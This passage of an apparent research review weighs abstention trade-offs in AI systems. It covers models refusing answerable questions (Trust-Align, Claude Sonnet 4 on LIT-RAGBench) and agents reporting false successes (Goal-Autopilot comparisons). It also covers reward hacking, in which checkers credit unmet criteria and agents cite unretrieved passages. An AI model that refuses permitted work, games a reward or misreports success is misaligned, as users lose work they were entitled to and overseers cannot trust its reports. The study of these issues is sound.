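A weak checker can also make a model worse as training continues. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of grading criteria on medical questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker kept improving. Even so, a reference panel judged that 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that the strong checker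 newly credited were unmet. The criteria concerned general answer quality, not citations.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight candidate citation judges and found that cheaper models were competitive but the judges differed substantially in the errors they made. Two judges with similar overall scores could therefore train a model to make different mistakes.

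In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for such a weakness before training. Their reward for search agents gave answer quality a weight of 1.15, but citing a real passage that the agent had never retrieved lowered the reward by only about 0.08. When they swapped citations to such passages into recorded answers, up to 6.7% of the edited answers scored at least as well as the originals. An extra penalty of 1.2 eliminated these cases in a test on 593 questions. A larger set of penalties still left 3.4%, because a swapped citation could trigger one penalty while avoiding another.

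They then trained two models that differed only in whether the reward included the extra penalty, and tested each on 256 questions from each of three benchmarks. With the penalty, the share of citations that were sound rose by 2.02 percentage points, and the share of the needed evidence that the model cited rose by 1.46 points. Both were measured against the benchmarks' own labels, so they reflect real improvements in support. But the penalty was meant to stop the model from citing passages it hadn't retrieved, and the model did this no less often.

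The likely reason is that the fault appeared in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. That rarity also makes it hard to credit the penalty with the improvement. Each reward had only one training run, so small chance differences early on could have produced two slightly different models.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a model that writes research reports, found no overall benefit from continuing to reward citations after step 650 of training. At that step, training was split into two branches, one of which dropped the citation reward. By step 1,300, the branch without the reward averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks, against 60.6 for the branch that kept it. Both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and the averages measure the quality of whole reports, so citation support could have changed without affecting them much. Neither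 this comparison nor Liu and colleagues' measured whether the models became more willing to say that they had found no evidence.

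## How much useful work is lost when a system declines more often?

A system that declines more often usually gives fewer correct answers too, but the size of the loss varies widely. Two models trained to abstain lost more than half of their correct answers. Adding a document search, however, made most models attempt more answerable questions and report more gaps in their knowledge. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a false answer does and who bears the consequences of a refusal.

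### Questions about items newer than the documents

Measuring the loss requires answerable and unanswerable questions that look alike. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built both kinds from the wiki of Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding items. They saved a copy of the wiki from March 31, 2025, and let models search only that copy. The unanswerable questions used facts from pages created later, which the copy lacked.

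1. A language model writes a short scenario from the old pages, such as a player riding a horse.
2. Software finds a related passage, in the old pages for an answerable question and in the new pages for an unanswerable one.
3. The model picks a fact from that passage and adds a question about it to the scenario.
4. A second model searches the old pages and rejects the question if they lack the answer to an answerable question or contain the answer to an unanswerable one.

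This produced 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but the copper version appeared on the wiki only in July 2025. Models might have learned about it in training, so Thakur and colleagues also asked the unanswerable questions without documents. They found no evidence that any model had learned the content of the new pages.

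They report three measures. The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which it responds that it lacks the information. Answer accuracy covers all answerable questions, with half credit for a partly correct answer and none for declining. A model that claims copper horse armor does not exist gets no credit for abstaining, because it lacks the information to support that claim.

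They tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step thinking, which made 40 configurations. The table shows four of these configurations, each given five retrieved passages.

| Model | Attempt rate | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 99.9% | 15.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 83.3% | 69.5% |
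| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 78.7% | 87.7% | 56.8% |

Caution does not have a fixed price. Gemini 3 Flash was as accurate as Qwen3.5 27B but admitted gaps more than four times as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the other hand, scored almost 13 points lower on accuracy than Gemma 4 31B for a gain of 4 points in correct abstention, which could be due to chance. (Gemma 4 31B also checked the questions and helped grade the answers, but it favored its own family by only about one point.)

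### What training to abstain cost

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain, and compared each with the model it was trained from.

| Model | Attempt rate | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 98% | 35.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
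| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | 44.9% | about 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 96% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the others.)

Both Trust-Align models became much better at admitting when they could not answer, but they also declined more than half of the questions that had answers. Even with the extra refusals, their accuracy on the questions they attempted barely changed.

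Some refusals lost no useful work. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, its base model scored 43.2%, so more than half of those answers would have been wrong. The base model must then have scored about 57% on the other 305, where Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2%. The training therefore led the model to answer somewhat easier questions, but slightly less accurately than before.

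The trade-off depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. On the benchmark's mix of 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, Trust-Align 3B gained about 161 correct abstentions and lost about 185 correct answers. If only 100 questions in 1,000 were unanswerable, it would gain 54 correct abstentions and lose 238 correct answers.

The test also put Trust-Align at a disadvantage, because its developers trained it to answer only from retrieved documents, while the benchmark lets models use their memory as well. The search missed the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions, but that can't account for a model declining 56% of them.

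Abstain-R1 lost much less. *Abstain-R1* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that the model refuses more reliably, explains better what is missing, and competes with much larger models. Thakur and colleagues' results are consistent with more reliable refusals, but part of the gain came from the prompt. When they gave the base model Abstain-R1's prompt, it abstained correctly on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training added about 12 points of correct abstention beyond that.

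Training moved the three models along the existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining, but none clearly beat the best combinations that ordinary models had already reached. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate while attempting more questions. The Trust-Align models abstained slightly more often than any other, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they attempted the fewest questions of any configuration.

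### Five more abstentions for 21 fewer answers

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured over-abstention more directly in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote 54 questions in Japanese about fictional companies, products and people, so that models could not answer from memory, and supplied documents containing the answers. They then removed or altered those documents to make 60 questions that call for abstention, and translated the whole set into English.

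| Model | Correct abstention, Japanese | Correct abstention, English | Over-abstention, Japanese | Over-abstention, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Across both languages, Claude Sonnet 4 handled five more of the 120 abstention questions correctly than GPT-5 did, but it also declined 28 of the 108 answerable questions, while GPT-5 declined seven. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, which suggests that some over-abstention comes from failing to understand the documents rather than from caution.

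The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each answerable question changes the rate by almost two percentage points. Claude's over-abstention more than doubled when the same questions were asked in English, so the exact rates are not robust.

A strict instruction can have a similar effect. *MARO* (2026) compared several systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. The strictest refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those false refusals, the search had found supporting evidence. The most permissive system scored 0.14 higher on the answerable questions, but only 0.06 higher across all 100, because the strict one earned full credit for refusing the ten unanswerable ones. With enough unanswerable questions in the test, the strict system would have scored higher overall.

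### Systems that improved on both measures

Retrieval improved both measures in 33 of Thakur and colleagues' 40 configurations. On average, adding documents raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, attempts from 90.6% to 97.3%, and accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5%. Joren and colleagues seem to contradict this, finding that documents make models abstain less, but every question in their study had an answer, so some of the lost abstentions were unnecessary.

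More searching undid part of the gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy rose only to 69.3%. On the benchmark's 1,000 questions, that is about 30 fewer correct abstentions and about six more correct answers. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about the "Sulfur Cube", a creature missing from the old pages. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same.

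A system can also improve by answering better before it decides what to withhold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two effects. Let $e$ be the share of all questions that a model originally gets wrong, $g$ the net share it gets right after training, $b$ the share that it would have got wrong but now withholds, and $c$ its coverage. The error rate among delivered answers is then

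$$r=\frac{e-g-b}{c}.$$

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. It delivers the other 70, of which 16 (23%) are wrong. If training corrects five of those 16 errors and the model still withholds the same 30 answers, 11 (16%) of the delivered answers are wrong, and users get five more correct answers.

The paper's method trains a model only for accuracy, then has a separate program withhold answers with low confidence. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, its error rate averaged 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three methods that train the model itself to abstain, when all answered the same share of questions. TruthRL, the strongest of the three, did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. TruthRL outperformed an untrained model with a good confidence measure almost entirely because its answers were better, since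 the two were equally good at choosing what to withhold. A separate confidence threshold lets an operator adjust how often the system declines, whereas the share of questions TruthRL answered barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

### How costly must a false success be?

The counts in *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) can be used to calculate when a completion gate is worthwhile for an agent that works unattended. If each true success scores 1 point, each false success scores $-\lambda$, and everything else scores 0, then over 1,050 runs each, Goal-Autopilot scores $80-10\lambda$, StateFlow $293-263\lambda$ and Reflexion $92-85\lambda$. Goal-Autopilot scores higher than StateFlow when $\lambda$ exceeds 213/253, the ratio of about 0.84 from the 3,150-run comparison, and higher than Reflexion when $\lambda$ exceeds 12/75, or 0.16.

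| Cost of a false success ($\lambda$) | Goal-Autopilot | StateFlow | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 293 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 161.5 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 7 |
| 5 | 30 | −1,022 | −333 |
| 10 | −20 | −2,337 | −758 |

If a person reviews every result anyway, a false success may waste only a few minutes, and StateFlow is the better choice. If a bad patch goes straight into a product, $\lambda$ could be far above 1. But even Goal-Autopilot scores worse than a system that does nothing when $\lambda$ is above 8. On SWE-bench Lite, where it had no true successes, it does so at any positive $\lambda$.

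The calculation ignores correct work that a system finished but did not claim, most of it Reflexion's. If someone found all of these results and counted them as full successes, the break-even point against Reflexion would rise from 0.16 to 2.4, and the one against StateFlow would fall to 0.74.

It also ignores the labor of handling stopped runs. Goal-Autopilot ended 960 runs without reporting success, against 494 for StateFlow. If each such run costs $c$ points of somebody's time, Goal-Autopilot beats StateFlow only when

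$$\lambda > \frac{213+466c}{253}.$$

The threshold is 1.03 at $c = 0.1$ and 1.76 at $c = 0.5$. The true value of $c$ may be nearer 0.5, because most of Goal-Autopilot's stops came before the agent had done any work, which left a person with the whole task.

These comparisons are between different systems, but Deng's early trial compared Goal-Autopilot with and without an audit of its plans. Across 21 runs with three weaker models, using a model judge as the auditor removed the three false successes but also cut true successes from six to three. The audit is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a false success matters more than losing a true one, though 21 runs are too few to put much weight on these numbers.

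### Declining part of an answer

A system can lose much less useful work by withholding only the claims it can't support instead of the whole report. Suppose a report contains ten sound claims, and a gate mistakenly blocks each one with a 5% chance, independently of the others. If the gate removes only the claims it blocks, the reader gets 95% of them on average. If one blocked claim holds back the whole report, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of such reports get through.

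*When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested questions with three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is enough. The supplied material covered one, two or all three parts. In 25 of the 30 cases, at least one part was not covered, so refusing the whole question whenever a part was missing would have discarded 35 of the 50 answerable parts.

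Partial answers preserved nearly all of the useful work. With no guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the question parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. With one added sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Claude still answered every covered part, while Llama withheld answers to 7% of them.

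The models still made some errors in the parts they answered. They tended to overstate the material, for instance by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No". Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%. The study is also small, uses cases written by one person, and counts a model as withholding an uncovered part even if the model just doesn't mention it.

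A partial answer can also be a less specific one. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models pages that named only the right answer's broader category. On multiple-choice questions, the models abstained less than they did with pages that had no information about the answer, and the extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. When the models answered in their own words, none found the exact answer, but 17.5% to 45.0% of responses gave the category. A gate that accepted only the exact answer would have blocked those responses, although the category, labeled as such, may be all the user needs.

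Declining the whole task is better than returning part of it when the parts depend on each other. In Kaynar and colleagues' revenue example, every row the agent added up was real, but the total was wrong because half the rows were missing. The agent could still have reported the sum, labeled as a subtotal. A software patch that lacks one necessary change, however, may be worth nothing.

### Who pays for a refusal?

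If a legal research tool declines to answer, the lawyer has to keep searching, but if it invents a case, the harm falls partly on the client, the opponent and the court. The lawyer may therefore want fewer refusals than the court would choose, and a vendor worried about losing customers may want the same.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, invented ones and, in most conditions, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers. They rated the invented answers as less accurate but still preferred them to refusals. Seeing a system sometimes refuse did not make participants consider its answers more accurate. Adding a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent.

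The questions came from a benchmark, so a wrong answer presumably had no consequences for the participants. People who had to act on the answers might judge refusals differently. But if developers train models on satisfaction ratings like these, they will reward fabricated answers over honest refusals.

The amount of useful work lost also depends on how much users think they know. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or gave no advice on a random subset. The abstentions made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. People who rated their expertise low tended to accept less of the advice they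 got, although all of it was sound, so they lost some of its benefit even on decisions where the AI did advise them.

### Do false blocks lead people to switch a gate off?

A gate that often blocks good work gives its users a reason to remove it, but no study seems to have measured how often they do. The nearest evidence is about people who ignore a system's advice or switch to something else. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which frequent alerts made clinicians less likely to accept them, and a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because weighing them took too much effort. Those doctors could ignore the advice, whereas someone blocked by a hard gate has to fix the problem, disable the gate or use another tool.

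Some users threaten to switch tools when a system keeps declining. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an AI research assistant designed to decline when its sources lack an answer. One found "I don't know" useful in itself, and another rephrased questions until the assistant answered. A third warned that they would switch to Google if it refused repeatedly. If users leave, the gate no longer protects them, and its logs will not show what they found elsewhere.

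False blocks can also recur. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, describes a script that searched commands for forbidden text. The script blocked a harmless documentation edit because it quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block happened again weeks later.

When fabrications are rare, most of a gate's blocks are mistakes, as with a citation checker, so the gate can look worse to its users as the model improves. For the hypothetical gate that catches 90% of fabricated claims and blocks 5% of sound ones, 18% of blocks are mistakes when the model fabricates 20 claims in 100, and 73% are mistakes when it fabricates two. An operator who records which check caused each false block can remove only that check, as Reddy and colleagues did with their faulty baggage rule.
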